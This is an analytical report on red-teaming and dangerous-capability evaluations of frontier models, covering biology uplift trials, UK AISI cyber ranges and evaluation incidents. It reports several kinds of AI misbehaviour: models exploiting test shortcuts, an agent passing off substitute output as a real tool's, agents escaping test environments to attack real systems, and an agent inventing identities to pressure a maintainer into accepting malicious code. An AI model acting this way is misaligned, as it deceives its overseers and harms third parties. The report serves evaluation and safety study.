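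The developer usually keeps changing the model during a longer test, so a weakness in an early snapshot may disappear before release, and a late change may introduce one that nobody has looked for. Red-teamers of GPT-4o used a series of snapshots from early March to late June 2024, although the model launched on 13 May. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 both early versions and final candidates for release. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic asked outside organisations to summarise their first findings so that it could try to reproduce them and compare the results with its own investigations of the snapshots and final version. Such checks take extra time at the end of a project, when time is usually shortest.

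### Instructions and records

Developers have to decide how closely to direct the work. OpenAI uses open-ended instructions to look for unfamiliar risks, but Ahmad and colleagues also describe more structured tests, in which the instructions set the subject, the threat model and the format for reporting findings. Fixed scenarios make it easier to compare testers or models, but they have the same blind spots as benchmarks. If every expert explores freely for a week, the developer may end up with many unrelated observations and no thorough examination of any one risk. It makes sense to explore first and use the results to write the scenarios, provided there is time for both.

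OpenAI tells each tester to document findings, usually in a set format. A typical record contains the exchange with the model, the type of risk, a severity rating (low to high, or numbered) and notes on how the tester chose the rating. The notes matter because one expert may rate an answer "high" for the damage it could cause, and another for how easily a beginner could use it. Records are harder to keep when a model uses several tools or works through a long conversation, since no single answer shows the whole problem.

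Companies differ on who assigns the rating. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, outside testers handed over their analyses and raw data, and Google DeepMind's experts rated the severity, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI had its biology panels for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 give the scores themselves. OpenAI's approach gives outsiders more influence over the result, but the scores rely on experts' guesses about novices rather than measurements of what novices can do.

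After testing, the developer's staff decide whether each finding violates an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they have to write one or change how they want the model to behave. A finding that the tester rated severe may therefore not count as a failure until the company agrees.

### From expert findings to automated tests

Because expert time is expensive, developers try to use each finding more than once. Ahmad and colleagues explain how OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3:

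1. Testers explored the system freely and found gaps in its protections, including in its handling of misleading images.
2. OpenAI took their prompts as examples and had GPT-4 write many more.
3. A classifier built on GPT-4 checked whether the system had refused each bad request or rewritten it enough before generating an image.

The company could then repeat the test quickly and cheaply on later versions. The method works only if the classifier judges correctly.

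OpenAI still reuses old attacks, although AI models now write many of them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they no longer work. It also used a fixed set of prompts from attacker models, and automated attackers derived from its internal red-teaming that adjust their approach over several turns. To pass a test against these adaptive attackers, the model has to avoid giving unsafe help in every one of *n* attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the model's chance of passing would be:

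*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, a model would withstand a single attempt 99% of the time but 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true figure could be lower. Readers can learn little from a robustness score unless they know how many attempts the test allowed.

Fixed tests also favour newer models. Attacker models wrote the prompts in Astra's fixed set to defeat its predecessors, so OpenAI expected those older models to do worse. OpenAI has also dropped two of its earlier prompt-injection tests because recent models score too highly for the results to be useful. Astra's jailbreak tests left out the filters in the released product, so they measured only one layer of protection.

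Automatic scoring can also exaggerate what a model can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

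## Biosecurity tests and the step from dangerous answers to real capability

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month project that used biology as a test case for red-teaming the company's models for national security risks. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing the model. Before the probing began, they helped write threat models that set out which information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how often the model would need to be right.

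The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement that Anthropic applied to its public service. They were trained in jailbreaking, which suggests that the model still refused some requests. Its answers were sometimes detailed, accurate and at an expert's level. Such answers were infrequent in most, but not all, of the areas they studied, and there were signs that larger models were more capable.

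Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious user's work compared with the internet alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It thought both effects were probably small in 2023, but expected them to grow quickly and the risk to become real within two or three years. The comparison with the internet rested on judgement, because Anthropic had not yet measured how much faster someone could work with a model than with a search engine. It listed this as future research. It kept the detailed findings private because they were sensitive, so outsiders cannot check which areas of biology caused concern.

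### Three groups of experts test ChatGPT Agent

Two years later, OpenAI published a much fuller account in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes tests by two outside organisations and a panel of individual experts. ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, could search the web, run code and work through a task in many steps.

Signature Science, which specialises in national security work in the life sciences, examined whether the model could help someone design a new biological threat. Its biosecurity and chemistry experts wrote their own scenarios and tried them on a version of the model without mitigations. They rated none of the interactions "Critical", the highest level of risk in OpenAI's framework. The model could bring together published research on modifying and creating threats, but the experts did not find that it helped significantly with designs that were new, feasible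 and dangerous. OpenAI does not report how many experts took part, how long they spent or whether anyone attempted the same scenarios without the model, so it is hard to tell how thorough the testing was.

Eight members of SecureBio's AI team tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent through the ChatGPT interface. They picked questions that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, usually got wrong, to see whether ChatGPT Agent could answer them, and added easier ones as a control. On 25 questions about practical virology, ChatGPT Agent did no better than o3. It answered the 10 control questions correctly and failed the 15 hard ones. On 10 questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, it got four right, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

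The agent's score of four out of ten could be partly luck. If o3 had a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, a model of the same ability would get at least four right about 5% of the time. But the score fits the testers' general impression that the agent matched o3 on most tasks and beat it on those that involved finding and combining several sources. They thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

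The agent also changed while SecureBio was testing it. On two other benchmarks, covering dangerous human pathogens and molecular biology, it stopped carrying out long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after a single step that usually took about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's. OpenAI disclosed the problem but did not report repeating the tests. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the agent knew less biology than o3.

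Two of the SecureBio testers were virologists who had worked with dangerous human viruses in the laboratory for six and ten years. They spent about 10 hours red-teaming the agent by hand to test its willingness to answer risky questions and the limits of its knowledge. They found that its citations were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. The agent could also handle a request with several parts, from background reading to practical help, in one conversation.

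In a separate task, the agent failed to install a biological design tool, wrote a substitute and presented its output as the real tool's. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same. An experienced biologist might notice, but a beginner who trusted the result could waste a lot of time on it.

The third group was seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity, who each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. Their total of 21 to 35 hours was far less than in Anthropic's 2023 project. On average, they rated the agent's success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to a specialist's level at answering questions and helping with troubleshooting, but was weaker at carrying out tasks itself, partly because of technical faults.

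The average score of 7.7 reflects how the experts rated the help they received. Nobody carried out the procedures, so it does not mean that 77% of the work would succeed in a laboratory. The experts' written comments are more informative than the average. They expected the biggest benefit to go to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and could judge what they read. For these users, the agent might reduce days of research to minutes. Less experienced users would still need practical skills, and the agent's errors could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. The experts were most worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

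### Why OpenAI chose the High classification

OpenAI also used fixed sets of questions, with mixed results. On 350 unpublished questions about virology experiments, ChatGPT Agent and every other model in the comparison, including the much older GPT-4o, scored above the human average of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about errors in laboratory protocols, ChatGPT Agent did best of the models tested but scored below the median expert's 42%. On a third set, about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, all the models beat the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates, which was 63%, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

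Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but as a precaution it treated the product as High. OpenAI's previous models were already close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that a series of small improvements could push a model past it.

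Classifying a model as High without waiting for proof is sensible, because nobody can measure the threshold precisely. If OpenAI had waited, it might have released several models, each slightly better than the last, without ever finding one that clearly crossed the threshold. But the classification is a decision about how much protection to apply, and it doesn't prove that novices can build weapons with the product. The decision led OpenAI to add more safeguards, which other specialists then tried to defeat.

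OpenAI's threat model also included a second route to harm, in which the model helps an expert. The panel's comments suggest that this route deserves at least as much attention as the first, because trained people can spot the model's mistakes. However, the definition of High concerns only novices.

### Expert biology tests in 2026

Anthropic's recent system cards combine expert red-teaming with controlled comparisons of people with and without access to a model. In an earlier Anthropic trial in 2025, groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no human uplift trials for OpenAI, Google DeepMind,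 Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic ran two uplift trials, one on creative biology and one on virology protocols. The system card also lists expert red-teaming and, separately, red-teaming with CAISI, a government body. The CAISI exercise related to AI Safety Level 4, which is stricter than the Level 3 that Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

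Claude Mythos Preview was tested in a virology trial two months later. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that participants using the model still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. Mean scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview in an agentic set-up. Anthropic also asked two experts with a background in chemical weapons defence to red-team the model.

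By June, Anthropic considered the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5 limited for people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons, but thought that Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5 had crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. A reader who saw only the judgement about Sonnet 5 could easily underestimate the risk from Mythos 5.

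OpenAI's public emphasis had moved towards computer intrusion. Its September list of the seven most important points about the safety of GPT-6 Astra began with cyber capability and did not include an assessment of biological capability. Comparing the two companies is also difficult because the ChatGPT Agent panel gave opinions on a scale of 1 to 10, while Anthropic's participants received scores on a set task, and these figures cannot be converted into each other.

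### How to measure uplift

An expert can establish that an answer is correct and that a skilled person could use it. Finding out whether a novice could act on the answer, or could have found the same information with a search engine, requires a different kind of test. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that red-teaming usually stops too early to answer either question. Exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and published reports rarely compare the results with what motivated people could do using ordinary tools.

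The criticism only partly applies to ChatGPT Agent. The seven experts considered who could use its answers and what might go wrong, and they compared it with other resources they knew. But no novice attempted the tasks.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the same tasks under at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as search engines, people who also have the AI model, and the model alone. They define the uplift ratio as:

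*U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it*

If the model raises the success rate from 2 in 100 to 5 in 100, the ratio is 2.5 and the difference, which Clymer and colleagues use, is 3 in 100. Ratios make it easier to compare studies that score people in different ways. But a rise from 1 in a million to 5 in a million has a higher ratio (5) than a rise from 40% to 80% (2), so a government deciding what to worry about needs both the ratio and the difference.

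If nobody succeeds without the model and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new capability, which calls for the closest scrutiny. But in a small study, one lucky participant could produce the same result.

The third condition shows what the person contributes. If people using the model do worse than the model alone, they are lowering its performance, and someone more skilled at using AI might achieve more. A second ratio is the performance of people using the model divided by that of people alone or the model alone, whichever is better. A value below 1 means that people and the model do worse together than one of them does alone.

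Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use safer tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether performance on these tasks predicts performance on other, similar ones. They give explaining more than a quarter of the variation in results as an example of strong prediction. That could still leave almost three-quarters unexplained, which is a large gap when the real task is too dangerous to test.

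They also want larger studies, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. For example, if a fivefold uplift is the smallest effect that matters for safety, they suggest including enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. A study may find no significant difference only because it had too few participants, so they want researchers who get that result to test whether any effect is small enough to be acceptable.

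### RAND's early study of attack planning

In the summer of 2023, RAND compared people planning biological attacks with and without language models. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the study. RAND divided researchers into 12 teams of three and asked each team to plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. RAND did not use classified information or require security clearances.

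Four biology experts and four security experts judged the plans on a scale of 1 to 9. Each plan received one score for its biology and another for its practical organisation, and these were combined as a geometric mean:

*viability = √(biology score × operations score)*

The viability score was the geometric mean of the biology and operations scores, which penalised a plan that was strong in one area and weak in the other. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a viability score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

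Plans by teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those by teams with only the internet. The p-value was 0.64, so a difference at least this large would be common even if the models had no effect. No plan was rated satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help plan a biological attack.

The study had several weaknesses. One of the models refused many detailed questions, so its teams often went back to the internet, which may have hidden some of what the model knew. Differences between the teams also seemed to matter more than access to a model. An extra team skilled at jailbreaking got the highest score, but mainly because its members read the scientific literature carefully. Only four experts judged its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

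Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that readers should not treat the findings of this study and another recent experiment as conclusive. He thought the results would be more useful as a guide to designing better studies. With only 12 main teams, RAND could not have detected a modest benefit, and the models it tested are now far out of date. The study also examined only planning, and Mouton and colleagues expected carrying out a plan, including the laboratory work, to be harder.

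### A randomised trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in the summer of 2025 that tested whether good answers from AI models would help novices do real laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that can block dangerous answers.

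Participants attended 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but had to work out the laboratory techniques without instruction. Their five tasks stood in for reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core steps were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus, using a common laboratory virus in place of a dangerous one. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

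Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without them. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore found no evidence that the models helped people finish the sequence, but its result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

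The main problem was that so few people succeeded. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It was better suited to detecting very large effects. The confidence interval excludes the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, so the trial provides some evidence against such a large effect on novices.

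The results for individual tasks were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The group with AI also finished the task about six days earlier. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of these were completed by more people in the AI group than in the other group.

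Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make someone 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Under this model, there was a 95% probability that the true ratio was between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes both a slight disadvantage and more than a twofold benefit. The probability of any benefit was 85.5%. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

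Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each stage of a project would also be wrong, because the same person tends to do well or badly at several tasks, and an early failure can prevent a later attempt. For the whole core sequence, the statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

### Good answers, limited help

Records of how participants used the models help explain the modest effect. Participants obtained step-by-step instructions for cell culture fairly easily but struggled more with assembling DNA, where the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but the requests were correct about as often as the other group's, so beginners who could not recognise a mistake made it earlier.

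Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Much of the difficulty of laboratory work is in handling equipment and recognising healthy cells, which video can show more easily than text. Over the eight weeks, participants in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those in the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

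AI models can help novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology questions and programming problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that included an expert comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so part of the novices' advantage may have come from extra time.

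The two studies used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better AI cannot explain why the uplift was so much larger in the computer-based tasks. The most likely reason is that Zhang's participants only had to write a correct answer, while Hong's had to carry out the procedure. The studies also differed in size and in the people they recruited. Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants, some of whom had experience evaluating language models, and the participants knew whether they were using AI.

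In Zhang's study, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so more skilled users might gain more than the participants did. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more heavily did no better at cell culture. Training people to question the models' answers might have helped more than heavier use, but neither study tested this.

Predicting uplift from benchmarks is risky. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating each new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and keeping human trials for spot checks and for cases where the estimate is worrying. This would save time, since a large trial can take months. But a forecast based on computer tasks would probably have overestimated the effect in Hong's laboratory, so such forecasts would need regular checks against practical work.

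Hong's figures also apply only to models available in mid-2025. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended, and most of the work relied on older systems. The participants avoided some of the obstacles a real attacker would face, because they had a stocked laboratory and did not have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. But they had only eight weeks and no reason to persist as long as a determined attacker might. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

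Neither study measured how much AI would help people who already have laboratory training. The ChatGPT Agent panel expected such people to gain the most, and Anthropic was concerned about well-resourced attackers using Mythos 5. Many trained biologists could complete the basic tasks without AI, so a trial with them would need a different comparison, such as how much sooner they finished with AI or how many failed attempts they avoided.

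## Cybersecurity tests and the accidents they caused

Cybersecurity testers can let a model carry out an actual attack on computers that exist only for the test, while biosecurity testers have to rely on expert opinion or harmless stand-in tasks. A program can usually check whether an exploit worked. For example, if a model has to fetch a file from a locked server, the program can compare the model's answer with the file's contents, so no one needs to judge how expert its explanation sounds.

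*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a completed task as conclusive evidence of a capability. The result sets a lower bound on what the model can do. How well an ability will carry over from one setting to another is less clear, which is the main weakness of cyber tests. A practice network runs real software, but its designers choose what it contains and who, if anyone, defends it.

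In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Scoring these tests still requires someone to check how the model got its answers, as with METR's tests of GPT-5.4.

Outside security testers measure how well a model can attack other people's systems, and they look for flaws in the AI product that might let an attacker turn it against its users.

### Measuring how well a model attacks

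UK AISI's shorter tests include capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

To track progress, UK AISI also estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set of short cyber tasks. It then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, known as the model's time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the horizon starts at *H₀* and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is:

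*H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)*

If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. If it doubles every eight months, as UK AISI estimated in November 2025, it nearly triples.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains why these figures are uncertain. AISI staff timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the tasks were too easy to measure the limit of its abilities.

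A real intrusion also involves dozens of linked steps on several machines, which short tasks cannot test. UK AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

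Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary IT systems that came first, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of finishing The Last Ones on each attempt, their results would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newer version was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which also suggests that it had improved.

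### What a simulated network leaves out

In The Last Ones, the model started with access to the network and faced no active defenders, defensive tools, or penalties for actions that would trigger an alarm in a real company. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

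UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security. The corporate, management and research systems are separate, and software automatically protects individual machines. The model has to take administrative control of the research systems.

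In this range, UK AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find, so a model that succeeds has found an unintended weakness. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because nobody could be sure that a route existed.

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never solved it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the institute had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and cost about $50, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

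In the table of main results, the counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Mathur also reports that an unrelated fault cut short one more GPT-6 Astra run.

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
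| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real target. No security team, human or AI, responded to alarms. UK AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. UK AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and to test models from starting positions both outside and inside the network.

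Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access and no human to guide them, and UK AISI thinks a larger budget or a better harness could improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes UK AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a description of what the models can do, but they might succeed less often against a defended company, because the missing defenders and the extra access both helped them in the test.

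Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The lack of defenders also makes the test more realistic for a company with no security team. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

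UK AISI's Zero Energy tested what the models could do alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, by contrast, measured only what novices could do with AI. A model that can complete an attack by itself would probably help a novice a great deal. But an experienced attacker might mainly work faster, and a test without human participants cannot measure how much faster.

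### Flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent. The product can use websites where its user is logged in, so an attacker who gained control of it could act in the user's name. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI received early access, which helped its team understand the system, and later tested the released product.

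The team found two previously unknown flaws. At first, it thought OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it developed a combined attack that succeeded about half the time. In certain circumstances, the attack could have let a sophisticated attacker control the systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

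A conventional security team working alone might have dismissed the flaws, because the attack also depended on a weakness particular to AI agents. CAISI's team had expertise in both conventional security and AI agents, and it had time to return to a finding that had looked harmless. A team with only a few days might not have done so.

An attack that works 50% of the time is still a serious threat. An attacker who tried it on three users would have a seven in eight chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. The product had already been released when CAISI found the flaws, so customers were exposed until OpenAI fixed them.

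The quick repair shows one practical advantage of looking for flaws in a product, which is that the developer can change the software and check that the attack no longer works. When testers find that a model is good at breaking into networks, the developer can add safeguards or restrict access, but the model keeps the ability. OpenAI published its account of CAISI's work as an example of a successful partnership, so the account is weak evidence of how quickly developers usually respond.

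### A faulty test environment at Irregular

Cybersecurity tests are safe only if the model cannot reach anyone outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an in-house test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside testers also had accidents that summer, for different reasons.

One accident occurred in an environment run by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' cyber capabilities. According to a commentary in SC Media, an OpenAI model was told it had no internet access when it did. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real web domain, and the model broke into the real site, treating it as part of the exercise.

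Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models reached real systems while working in third-party test environments. Two of the organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the access. In one case, a model published a malicious package in a public software registry, and real computers downloaded and ran it. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July and blamed a misconfiguration in a third-party environment.

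Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but this is a poor measure of how dangerous the faulty set-up was. The rate should be calculated only from the runs that used that set-up, which may have been a small part of the total. Anthropic learned of the intrusions from a review done afterwards, too late to stop them.

SC Media reports that, according to Irregular, the incidents its customers publicly disclosed all resulted from the same fault in one evaluation scenario. Johnson, in CyberScoop, quotes a developer as saying that Irregular had told it about related incidents involving other labs in the same environment. When several developers depend on the same firm, one mistake can affect all of them.

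Irregular fixed the fault and notified those affected. It has also described further work on documenting its set-ups, sharing forensic evidence and checking its environments again. The SC Media commentary recommends going further, with three requirements in testing contracts:

- a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, its network rules and targets, and the settings of the model and its safeguards
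- a duty to warn customers if their tests used an environment that later proves faulty, even if the fault came to light during someone else's test
- a right for customers to ask which of their past runs used the faulty configuration.

These demands are sensible because, without such records, a firm that discovers an error months later may have to reconstruct its old tests by hand. A promise in the contract that the environment is isolated would not help the firm find out who was affected.

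Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its internal ones. By 31 August it had resumed outside testing with a new classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This would address the fault at Irregular, where nobody meant the model to have internet access. It is less clear how well the classifier would work when testers provide that access deliberately.

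### UK AISI's own incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation that compared two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. The developers' cyber filters were off, and UK AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

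Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), taking 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 runs (3%), taking two. The percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, because some later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

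In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer in charge into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so it may have continued for three days. The institute had general security monitoring but no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked.

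Several mistakes contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so this error cannot be the whole explanation. UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for certain purposes, because it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The institute had considered internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as the models improved.

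An experienced team made these errors. In March UK AISI had published a benchmark that measures whether agents can escape from a sandbox, the isolated system in which a test runs. In April it had reported that an agent in one of its own sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity. This work would not necessarily have prevented the July incident, in which no agent escaped from the sandbox. A developer choosing an outside tester therefore needs to ask about monitoring, network rules and emergency shutdown as well as skill in cybersecurity.

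UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. With support from the NCSC, it had tightened its control of internet access, introduced monitoring during each run and reassessed the design of its evaluations and test environments. It had also promised extra checks that models can solve each task by the intended route.

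### Testing GPT-6 Astra inside a simulation

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, UK AISI also tested whether the model would attempt something similar to what Mythos 5 had done. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the tests. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people trust and install. All the targets were simulated, and the model's cyber filters were off.

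In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. The simulations measured whether a model would attack targets that testers had not given it, while The Last Ones and Zero Energy measure whether it can attack an assigned target.

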